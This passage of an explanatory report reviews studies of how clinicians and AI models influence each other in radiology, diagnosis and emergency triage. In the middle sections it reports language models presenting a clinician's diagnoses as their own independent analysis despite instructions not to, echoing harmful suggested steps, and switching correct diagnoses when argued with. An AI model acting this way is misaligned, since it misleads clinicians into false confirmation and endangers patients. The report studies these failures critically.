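Evidence from routine work casts some doubt on the last assumption. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of its flags at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. Their use of AI evidently changes with experience. They may have learned when the software was right, or started checking less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is not a sensitive enough measure to show which explanation is right.

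Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since called for a clear separation between the roles of AI and radiologists in an editorial, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). The experiment supports separating the roles when the AI is an image model that produces a probability. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether this also holds for generative AI.

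### X-rays that eight models could not tell apart

A hospital that divides work between radiologists and models needs to know where the radiologists add something. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* applies the method from the bleeding studies to 500 chest X-rays, looking for groups of patients whom a class of models, here eight leading entries from a public competition, cannot tell apart. Eight radiologists had also read the X-rays. The researchers treated the majority vote of five as the correct answer and compared the other three with the models.

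The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Over all 500 images, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But in a group of 148 images (29.6 per cent), every model classified atelectasis as present. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had atelectasis and 42 did not.

| | Atelectasis found, of 106 | False alarms, of 42 | Total errors |
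|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 106 | 42 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 24 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 22 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 34 | 41 |

The paper concludes that all three radiologists outperformed every model in this group. It measures performance by the correlation between answers and truth, which is zero for the models because each gave every patient the same answer, so any radiologist who did better than chance would beat them. Two radiologists each made one fewer error than the models, and the third made nine more. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 people but missed 17, which is a bad trade if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

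The radiologists' answers contain information. When the first radiologist answered "present", 79 per cent of the patients had atelectasis, compared with 49 per cent when the answer was "absent". But the answer would change a decision only if the hospital's threshold for treating or investigating lay between those two figures. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the typical radiologist treated a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of about 33 per cent. At that threshold, the hospital would treat all 148 patients as having atelectasis, whatever this radiologist answered.

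These radiologists saw only the image, so they added skill rather than private information, and a ninth model might have the same skill. Such models usually produce a score that someone then converts to "present" or "absent", and the scores might already have separated some of the 148. The researchers call the result a lower bound on what radiologists could contribute, since in practice radiologists would know more about the patient. They got similar results for two of the four other findings they examined and had too little data to tell for the remaining two.

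### From the X-ray to the triage desk

The AI in the experiment lacked the patient's history only because of how its developers had trained it. Hospitals had already recorded all of that history, but privacy rules made it hard to assemble for training. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a reviewer can read a file that the model lacks. Triage software usually has the vital signs and often the notes, but it may lack a patient's colour or a daughter's remark. The experiment provides little evidence about the value of such details, which could be worth more or less than 4 per cent.

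Ignoring the overlap between the reviewer's information and the model's may do less harm in triage than in radiology. A radiologist and an image model examine the same picture, but a nurse's impression of how a patient looks comes from a different source than a risk score based on age and past diagnoses. If the score relies mainly on the pulse and blood pressure she has just measured, however, her position is closer to the radiologist's.

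The radiologists were also under less time pressure than a triage nurse. They took 2.8 minutes per patient on average, compared with the five minutes allowed for a whole Manchester triage, but they had no time limit and nothing else to do in those minutes. A nurse has to question the patient, take measurements and type while other people wait. She has less time to work out how much of a score reflects what she already knew, so there is no reason to expect her to weigh it better than the radiologists did.

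Giving each case to only one reader transfers least well to triage. The policy in the experiment uses only the AI's prediction to decide which cases need a human reader, which is reasonable when the AI has nearly all the relevant information. In triage, it would take the nurse away from patients whose recorded data look reassuring, including people like Mrs A, who had satisfactory vital signs and a pain score of 2. It would also save less money, because somebody would still have to meet the patient to take the measurements.

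A more limited version would suit triage better. The nurse would see every patient, but the software would show its rating only when the predicted risk was very high or very low. The radiologists did worst with AI advice in the middle range. A hospital could test the idea by randomly hiding the middle ratings from some nurses.

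## How clinicians and models influence each other's answers

The AI in the chest X-ray experiment read only the image, so nothing the radiologists thought could change its prediction. A language model also reads whatever a clinician types. If a nurse types that a patient is grey and sweating, she gives the model a fact it lacked. But if she types that he probably has reflux, the model's answer may depend partly on her opinion, and the hospital may no longer have two independent judgments.

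A nurse's opinion can still help a model, because it may reflect things she noticed but did not write down. But it does harm if she then treats the model's agreement as confirmation. In the earlier example of a rare disease, the chance of disease was 6.5 per cent when the doctor flagged a patient and 83 per cent when an AI independently did so too. If the AI reads the doctor's opinion first and copies it in one case in ten, the chance after two flags is only about 32 per cent. If it copies half the time, the chance is about 11 per cent. Most people whom the doctor flags are healthy, so even occasional copying produces many false confirmations.

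Two recent studies measured how clinicians and models influence each other's answers. Both used written diagnostic cases rather than live triage, so the clinicians had never seen the patients and had no information the model lacked.

### Asking the model first or second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to read an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from.

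The AI was GPT-4 with a custom prompt. Physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case and could read the AI's analysis before answering. Those in the AI-second group answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed or Google, and then pasted in the case and their answers. The prompt told the AI to analyse the case independently and then produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's. The physician could then revise her answers.

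| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with the AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% |

The AI alone scored 90 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 87 per cent according to its results. The discussion gives a median of 89.5 per cent, so the abstract probably rounds the median while the results give the mean. The AI alone scored highest on either figure, so the trial found no complementarity, but the difference was not statistically significant and the graders scored only 30 of the AI's answers.

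Both groups did clearly better than physicians with conventional resources. In the older trial with the same six cases, which Brodeur and colleagues also reported, access to GPT-4 hardly raised physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to how they designed the collaboration. That is plausible, but the participants also differed. About 32 per cent in the older trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in the newer one, where a facilitator also showed physicians how to paste in the whole case. The 75 per cent score for conventional resources comes from the AI-second group's own first answers. Those physicians then saw the AI's opinion and looked at each case again, and the second look alone might have improved some answers.

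The order made no clear difference to the total score. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable, the AI-first group led by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16). That lead is only suggestive because this was one of several secondary comparisons.

In the AI-second group, the actionable score, which runs from 0 to 4, rose in 52 cases (36 per cent) after the physician read the AI's opinion and fell in 12 (8 per cent). The gains totalled 102 points and the losses 13. Thirteen cases improved by three or four points and none fell by more than two, so the AI helped mainly by improving poor answers. However, the scale does not measure harm to patients, so a physician who drops an urgent test might lose only one point.

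### Opinions that come back as agreement

The trial's facilitator noticed that the AI did not seem to be following the instruction to analyse each case independently. The researchers therefore took a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group, and counted how many of the physicians' original diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis. In the AI-first group, the AI had not received any physician's answers, so the researchers compared its analysis with what physicians in the other group had written about the same case. This gave a baseline for how much the two overlap when neither has influenced the other.

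All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48 per cent of the AI-second cases and 3 per cent of the AI-first cases (14 cases versus one). All of the physician's next steps appeared in 52 per cent and 24 per cent, respectively. The researchers chose this analysis only after reading the transcripts, and the sample covers two of the six cases. Still, the first gap is large, and it appeared despite an explicit instruction to prevent it.

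A physician who reads the comparison table cannot easily tell when the AI has repeated her own opinion, because a diagnosis marked as coming from both of them looks like one they reached separately. At least 96 per cent of physicians in each group agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. In the AI-second group, some of that confidence probably came from the AI repeating their own opinions.

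If the AI answers first, the physician's list cannot influence it, but the AI's list may influence the physician, who reads it before writing her own. Everett and colleagues call both effects anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first opinion or detail received. They demonstrated anchoring in the AI but only suggest it in the physicians, because they did not record what physicians in the AI-first group would have answered alone.

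### Content steering

A larger experiment by some of the same researchers shows when this influence helps and when it does harm. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight language models. Many of the configurations differed only in how much reasoning the model did before it answered. Each one analysed every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

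- The model received only the case.
- It also received expert input, consisting of the diagnoses and next steps that the journal's clinicians had considered, including the correct diagnosis.
- It received misleading input instead. The researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.

Although the prompt told the model not to mimic the clinician, the model's list contained at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 93.5 per cent of runs with the expert input, compared with 65.8 per cent without it. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3 to 53.8 per cent. Lopez and colleagues call this content steering, in which a model adopts diagnoses or plans from the clinician's input, beyond those it would have produced anyway, and presents them as its own analysis. They distinguish it from sycophancy,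 in which a model openly agrees with the user, because a clinician can recognise open agreement.

The models included the correct diagnosis more often when they were given expert input, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain came from repeating the clinician's list, which already contained the correct diagnosis. The models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, but that does not prove better reasoning either, because even a guess is more likely to be right when it comes from a short list that contains the answer.

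Misleading input lowered the inclusion of the correct diagnosis by 5.4 points on average. The effect varied greatly between models.

| Model | Change with misleading input, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | −17.2 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | −11.7 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | −3.9 |
| GPT-5 at higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
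| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 |

One average is about four times the other, but that ratio overstates the good that clinicians' input does relative to the harm, because a clinician who has already thought of the right diagnosis gains little when the model repeats it. She most needs a second opinion when the right diagnosis is missing from her list, which is the misleading condition. GPT-5 without reasoning supplied the missing diagnosis in 75.5 per cent of runs when it had only the case, and in 65.1 per cent when it also had the clinician's list. Adding her list therefore reduced how often the model supplied the diagnosis by about one-seventh, though it still did so in most runs.

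The misleading condition was also fairly mild, because the input omitted the correct diagnosis but included no argument for a wrong one. Some models may have been trained on the published cases, which would have made misleading input less likely to change a correct diagnosis. Such input is not unusual. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 25 of 92 sets of physicians' answers lacked both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. When the researchers gave those real answers to GPT-4o, the results were similar.

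### Harmful suggestions and two remedies

The misleading input contained 246 next steps that could harm a patient, for example by delaying the right test or adding an unnecessary procedure. Clinicians used a World Health Organization scale to rate how serious the harm could be. Lopez and colleagues then measured harmful echoing, in which the model repeats one of these steps among its own recommendations. The table gives averages across the 21 configurations.

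| Worst likely harm | Steps repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The middle column overstates the danger of a single consultation. A model that repeats a step in 10 per cent of runs has an 88 per cent chance of repeating it at least once in 20 runs. The column also includes steps that the model might have recommended without prompting. Gemini 3 Pro at its higher setting repeated 39 per cent of the mildly harmful steps at least once, although the clinician's input hardly changed how often it recommended them. A better measure is how much the clinician's input increases the share of harmful steps that appear in an average run. The increase was 34 percentage points for GPT-4o, 15.5 for GPT-5 without reasoning and at most 0.5 for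 Gemini 3 Pro.

One remedy is to run the model repeatedly and keep only the advice that recurs in more than half of the runs. The right-hand column shows which harmful steps would remain after this filter. The filter also removed 20.5 per cent of the helpful steps that the expert clinicians had suggested. Lopez and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, and it may be, but their figures compare the filtered advice with everything that came up in 20 runs. A hospital would want to compare it with the single answer a clinician normally gets.

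Keeping only the steps that a model repeats in most runs removes its occasional lapses but not its consistent errors. Only about 27 of the harmful steps were in the most serious category, and GPT-4o repeated eight of them in most runs, so this filter would have kept all eight. Twenty runs of one model are much less informative than the opinions of 20 doctors, because the runs share the model's consistent errors. The filter could also discard a correct but unusual idea that appears in only a third of the runs.

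The other remedy is to state the clinician's uncertainty. The researchers added a sentence before the clinician's input that began "I am not confident in my reasoning", and in a separate test told the model that the user was inexperienced. They tested each change alone and both together on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5 and Gemini, every version recovered the correct diagnoses that the models had lost because of misleading input. Results for Claude were a little less consistent. Expert input remained beneficial in every version.

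The share of moderately harmful steps that recurred in most runs fell from 24.2 to 1.2 per cent, averaged over the three models and the three versions. The most serious steps were harder to suppress. GPT-5 had repeated about 11 of the 27 at least once, and it repeated between 10 and 14 with the different versions.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that software should ask clinicians to flag their doubts. But the most dangerous input comes from clinicians who are confident and wrong, and they will not flag any. Since the sentence did not spoil the benefit of expert input, a hospital could add it to every prompt. The hospital would have to check the effect on its own model, because prompts do not always protect against bad input. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, changes to the prompt gave only limited protection against biased input from patients.

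### When the clinician argues back

A clinician who disagrees with a language model can also argue with it. Lopez and colleagues asked each model to choose a final diagnosis, then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if it was right.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
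| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is a likelihood ratio like the one for the nurse's cue. It shows how strongly a switch suggests that the clinician was right. A switch by GPT-4o was almost no evidence, because it nearly always switched. When GPT-5 with more reasoning switched, the odds that the clinician was right rose about fourfold. But it also failed to switch in response to nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments, so the absence of a switch was only weak evidence that the clinician was wrong. The comparison is rough, because the models made their initial mistakes on different cases.

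Whether the clinician gave reasons for disagreeing also affected how often models abandoned a correct diagnosis, but the direction of the effect differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of runs when she gave reasons and in 16.5 per cent when she only asserted the alternative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, giving reasons lowered the figure from 73.9 to 42.9 per cent. Clinicians who have learned how one model reacts to disagreement could therefore misjudge how another will react.

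### Automation bias

Models can also influence the people who use them, which can lead to automation bias, as may have happened among the Allegheny screeners who saw mistaken labels. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, gave the AI's probabilities too little weight.

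*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received correct advice throughout, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group scored 14 points lower after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

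The trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the 28-point difference may reflect help that the second group did not get. Only the rest would be automation bias, meaning harm from believing the errors.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a remedy in a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). The 72 AI-trained physicians could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. In three cases, the advice again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw a nudge, made up of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of the advice for each case, with a coloured light.

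The ratings came from three language models. They were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to the trial's registration, which Lahore University of Management Sciences filed under the same title. The light was red if the models' average confidence in the advice was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the nudge helped in these six cases, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The overall score combines performance on correct and flawed advice, so it does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting errors. A warning can also make people doubt good advice, and a hospital would want to know how often that happened.

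The nudge may also work less well outside the trial. Half of the advice was wrong, so the physicians had far more to gain from a warning than they would with a tool that is usually right. The researchers also inserted the errors on purpose, and three good models can probably spot a planted mistake more easily than one that language models tend to make themselves, especially as one of the raters had also supplied the advice.

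A light of this kind would not protect a triage patient whose most important sign is missing from the record. All three raters would read the same reassuring text as the first model, so the light could be green even when the nurse can see that the patient is ashen. A nurse who has learned to rely on the light might then be less willing to override the model.

Physicians may not discover such errors from experience. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified patients into groups and physicians could see how a treatment worked in each group. The treatment worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and for neither in the second. The physicians trusted the classification in both experiments, and in the second they did not realize that the treatment was useless.

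A trial with real patients gives a more reassuring result. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by physicians who did not. They take this as evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot, or if its assessments had matched what they would have written anyway.

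### Who should answer first

The results on written cases slightly favour showing the AI's opinion early. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI-first group did at least as well as the AI-second group. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians got them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards.

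In those cases, however, the AI had all the information that the physicians had, and in the trial it scored higher than physicians working without it. A physician who moves towards its answer will usually improve, even if she stops thinking for herself. A triage nurse can see things that the software was not given. If she reads "low urgency" before she looks at the patient, she may pay less attention to his colour, and her rating would then miss information that the software also lacks. Neither of the two main studies tested this, but the risk is a good reason to run a trial before adopting the AI-first order at a triage desk.

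An alternative is to keep the two judgments separate. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The outcome is the same as a majority vote of the AI and two people, but the second person is needed only when the first person and the AI disagree.

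The researchers calculated how this procedure would have performed on ten existing datasets, including skin-cancer diagnoses and judgments about fake videos. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own judgment adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the second person independently sided with a correct AI 71 per cent of the time. Some of the gain presumably comes from the extra person, whom the procedure needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

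Compared with ordinary advice, the procedure did about 10 points better when the AI was right and about 12 points worse when it was wrong, so it is the better choice if the AI is right more than about 53 per cent of the time. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time across the ten datasets, but it would be right less often for patients whose records don't show the danger they are in. The tie-breaker would have to see those patients, because a doctor who looked only at Richard's note would probably have voted with the software.

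Triage staff could make independent judgments without putting the decision to a vote. The nurse would first write down her observations, such as grey skin or a relative's remark, and separately choose an urgency level that the software could not read. The software would then produce its own rating from the patient's record and her observations. She would see this rating only after choosing hers, then compare the two and make the final decision. This order would let the software use her observations while preventing either initial rating from influencing the other.

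Clinical notes mix facts with opinions. A model given the note "Chest pain after lifting, probably muscular" receives both the symptom and the writer's opinion about its cause. The o1 model in the study of Boston emergency cases received a presumptive diagnosis along with the triage note, so even its answers may not have been fully independent of the staff's. Separate fields for observations and impressions would help, but they would take a busy nurse longer to fill in.

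A hospital that stores each of these ratings separately, which it must do anyway to judge overrides, can see what the software changed. The hospital could run the model with and without the clinician's observations to measure what they add. A further run that includes her opinion would measure content steering, much as Lopez and colleagues did. If the hospital kept only the final exchange, it could not tell whether the clinician and the model had agreed independently or one had repeated the other.

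## How details in the record mislead reviewers and models

A nurse and a model that never see each other's ratings can still make the same mistake, because both may rely on the same record. Even an accurate detail in that record can mislead them. A patient may have heart failure, or may have come to the department 17 times in a year, and still have a new and dangerous illness today.

### Heart failure as the reason for the visit

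When someone with heart failure becomes breathless, the obvious explanation is that the heart failure has got worse, but the cause could also be a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined whether a few words typed at triage made emergency doctors less likely to look for a clot.

One study used records of 108,019 visits to American veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients who had a diagnosis of heart failure and were short of breath. Before the doctor saw each patient, a triage nurse entered a reason for the visit based on what the patient said. In 4.1 per cent of visits, this entry mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure). Since every patient already had the diagnosis, mentioning it gave the doctor little new information.

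The researchers compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for recorded differences between patients. These included four of the seven items in the Wells score, the clot score that the practitioner used for Richard.

| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time until that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctor ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
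| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Ly and colleagues interpret the result as anchoring mainly because of the last row. Testing fewer patients would have made sense if a mention of heart failure indicated a lower risk of a clot, but about the same share of patients turned out to have a clot with or without the mention. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.23 to +0.36 percentage points, so the risk could have been about a fifth lower when the entry mentioned heart failure. Doctors, however, tested a third fewer of these patients.

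This affected few patients. Among patients whose entry mentioned heart failure, 43 had a clot diagnosed within 30 days, and emergency doctors had found only two. Among patients with clots whose entry did not mention it, emergency doctors had found 231 of 1,081, or 21 per cent. At that rate they would have found about nine of the 43, so the mention may have delayed about seven diagnoses in 4,392 visits. Doctors diagnosed most clots later in both groups, and Ly and colleagues think that anchoring probably causes only a small part of all delays.

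They also discuss other explanations. The nurse may have mentioned heart failure because she knew the patient kept coming back with it, or the doctor may have seen swollen legs that nobody entered in the data. Both would be private information, and could have been good reasons to suspect heart failure. The patient may also have told them both that it was his heart again, in which case the doctor was reacting to the patient instead of the entry. But if any of these had been a good reason not to test for a clot, fewer of the patients should have had a clot.

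The 30-day figures are an imperfect measure of who had a clot on arrival because they include clots that formed later, perhaps during a hospital stay. Patients whose entry mentioned heart failure had more severe heart failure on average, so they may have developed more clots after the visit, which could hide a lower risk on arrival. But doctors who test less may miss some clots, which would hide a higher risk. The study is strong evidence that doctors treated the two groups differently, and reasonably good evidence that they were wrong to do so.

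### Labels that move patients down the queue

Such details affect language models too. Philip Jarrett and colleagues used emergency department records from California and Massachusetts to pair patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later deteriorated. The researchers asked three open-source language models to choose which patient in each pair should have priority, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a press release from the researchers' own institution. When the records contained only neutral clinical information, all three models did much better than chance at choosing the patient who later deteriorated. The researchers then added a single detail and checked whether the choice changed.

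Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports 221,556 comparisons involving 18 kinds of detail. Describing a patient as a frequent visitor turned models away from choosing the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4 per cent of comparisons, and it did some harm in every model and dataset. Mentioning a psychiatric history had the same effect in up to 9.5 per cent. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. Both percentages are the worst results, and the models differed considerably.

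According to Alexander, the researchers added the detail to the summary of the patient who was going to deteriorate, so any loss of priority was bound to be a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that the models lower a patient's priority because of these labels, but weaker evidence that doing so would be wrong on average. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, a model that ranked them slightly lower would be right more often than wrong.

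The researchers also compared neutral and stigmatizing wording, and the stigmatizing version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the examples in the press release differ in content as well as tone. One describes a patient with opioid use disorder who is on maintenance therapy, and the other describes a patient who injected heroin that day. The second patient is at higher risk of an overdose or a serious infection, so the heroin use should raise his priority, and a model that lowers it is wrong.

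### A friend who says it is nothing

Patients also pass on other people's opinions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how these opinions affect ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results, for 60 cases in total. They sent each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced barriers to care, and whether the message included a reassuring remark. According to heise online's *ChatGPT Health*, the remark was that friends did not find the symptoms worrying.

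The remark mattered in borderline cases, where the researchers accepted either of two neighbouring urgency levels.

| | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases in which the answer shifted | 8 of 240 (3.3%) | 32 of 240 (13.3%) |
| Clearly urgent cases that the tool under-triaged | 20 of 112 (17.9%) | 15 of 112 (13.4%) |

The remark made a shift about four times as common in borderline cases, so the published odds ratio of 11.7 makes the effect sound larger than it was. Only three of the 480 borderline answers were less urgent than the researchers considered acceptable, so nearly all the shifts towards lower urgency still ended at an acceptable level. In clearly urgent cases, the remark had no statistically significant effect, and under-triage was slightly less common when the remark was included.

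Giving a friend's opinion some weight may be reasonable when a case is borderline. Friends can see the patient, and Mrs A's daughter knew something that no measurement would have shown. In this test, however, the remark carried no information, because the researchers added it to half of the messages regardless of the illness. The test therefore doesn't show how much such remarks reveal about real patients.

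The test is better known for the finding, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. That figure comes from 64 answers about just two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). The tool under-triaged in 33 of those answers, and 28 of the 33 errors were about the asthma attack. It never under-triaged in a separate set of 128 answers about four classic emergencies. One of the four was an aortic dissection with sudden, tearing chest pain that spread to the back. Richard's pain had faded to a dull ache by the time anyone recorded it, so his record would have been a harder test.

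Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models. On the same two illnesses, the models under-triaged in 17 per cent of answers in the original format, which required a single letter. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models reply in prose, the rate was 50 per cent. But in all of those misses, the model advised same-day care, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours". A failure rate of more than half is therefore a poor estimate of how often such a tool would fail real patients in an emergency.

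Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that some models may be easier to mislead in emergencies than ChatGPT Health was. They gave two models the asthma and diabetes cases without objective data, using all 16 versions of each. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in only 7 versions of the asthma case and 9 of the diabetes case, and its answers varied most when the reassuring remark was present.

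### When the nurse and the software make the same mistake

A label that misleads the software does less harm if the nurse notices the mistake. But she may have read the same label.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, and that the nurse and the software each miss 20 of them. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only four of the patients. Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000 patients have a misleading label, such as "frequent visitor", and that 20 of these are seriously ill. The label is unrelated to risk, because one patient in ten is seriously ill with or without it. But the nurse and the software each miss 60 per cent of the seriously ill patients with the label and only 10 per cent of those without it.

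| | Seriously ill | Missed by the nurse | Missed by the software | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the label | 20 | 12 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Without the label | 80 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 20 | 8 |

The nurse and the software are each as accurate as before, but together they now miss eight patients instead of four, and seven of the eight have the label. Suppose for simplicity that each correctly clears 80 per cent of the non-urgent patients, whether or not they have the label. When both call a patient non-urgent, the chance that he is seriously ill is then 0.2 per cent without the label and about 6 per cent with it. A hospital that assumed their errors were independent would put the chance at 0.7 per cent for every such patient.

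Keeping the two ratings separate stops the software from adopting the nurse's diagnosis, but the nurse and the software can still both react to the label. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that calls in a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree. That would not help here, because nobody would look again at the eight patients whom both had missed. A second person who relied on the same record might also be misled. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that staff can copy a stigmatizing term from one note to the next, where several clinicians then read it.

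Ly and colleagues studied only doctors, and Jarrett and colleagues studied only models, so neither study shows how often both misjudge the same patient. There is some reason to expect that they do. UT Southwestern compares the models' reaction with human triage of patients whom staff call "frequent flyers". *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), a paper on how stigmatizing notes affect language models, cites research linking emergency physicians' use of "sickler" to negative attitudes towards people with sickle cell disease.

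Staff can also give patients with a stigmatized condition too high a priority. HealthDay's *Over-, Undertriage in ED Common for Children With Behavioral Health Symptoms* (2026) describes a study of 15 American emergency departments in which staff over-triaged 57.1 per cent of visits by children with behavioural symptoms and under-triaged 8.5 per cent. If a model ranked such children too low, staff would often err in the opposite direction, and review could correct some of these errors.

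Clinicians may also be better than models at revising an assessment as they learn more. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models triage conversations in stages, starting with the exchange about the main complaint. They measured agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large errors count more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given complete written records. They scored lower on the conversations, and seeing more of a conversation generally didn't help. Removing the opening exchange changed their accuracy throughout, whereas removing later parts made almost no difference.

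The models did detect the later information. Two of them could pick out warning signs from the rest of the conversation, and found more in the most urgent cases. Yet in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, the probability they assigned to the correct level typically fell by a factor of two to six from the first stage to the last.

Three clinicians read 50 of the same conversations and chose when to commit to an urgency level. They tended to wait longer than the models and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30. This comparison may make the clinicians look better than they would in practice. Language models wrote most of the conversations, including these 50, from hospital records with a known urgency level, so they may be tidier than real ones. The test also measures agreement with that level, not what happened to the patient. Still, it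 suggests that a person who hears the whole conversation won't necessarily give its opening too much weight, as the models do.

A second model would have helped less, because the six models agreed with one another more than with the correct triage level. A hospital that treated agreement between two of them as confirmation would often have accepted a wrong level.

### Checking a detail against outcomes

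To find out whether a detail is useful or misleading, a hospital can apply the comparison that Ly and colleagues made:

1. Choose an outcome that matters for the decision, and follow up all patients in the same way.
2. Group patients who are otherwise similar, for example by the score that the software gives them without the detail.
3. Within each group, compare the outcome in patients with and without the detail.
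4. Compare how reviewers and software rated the same patients.

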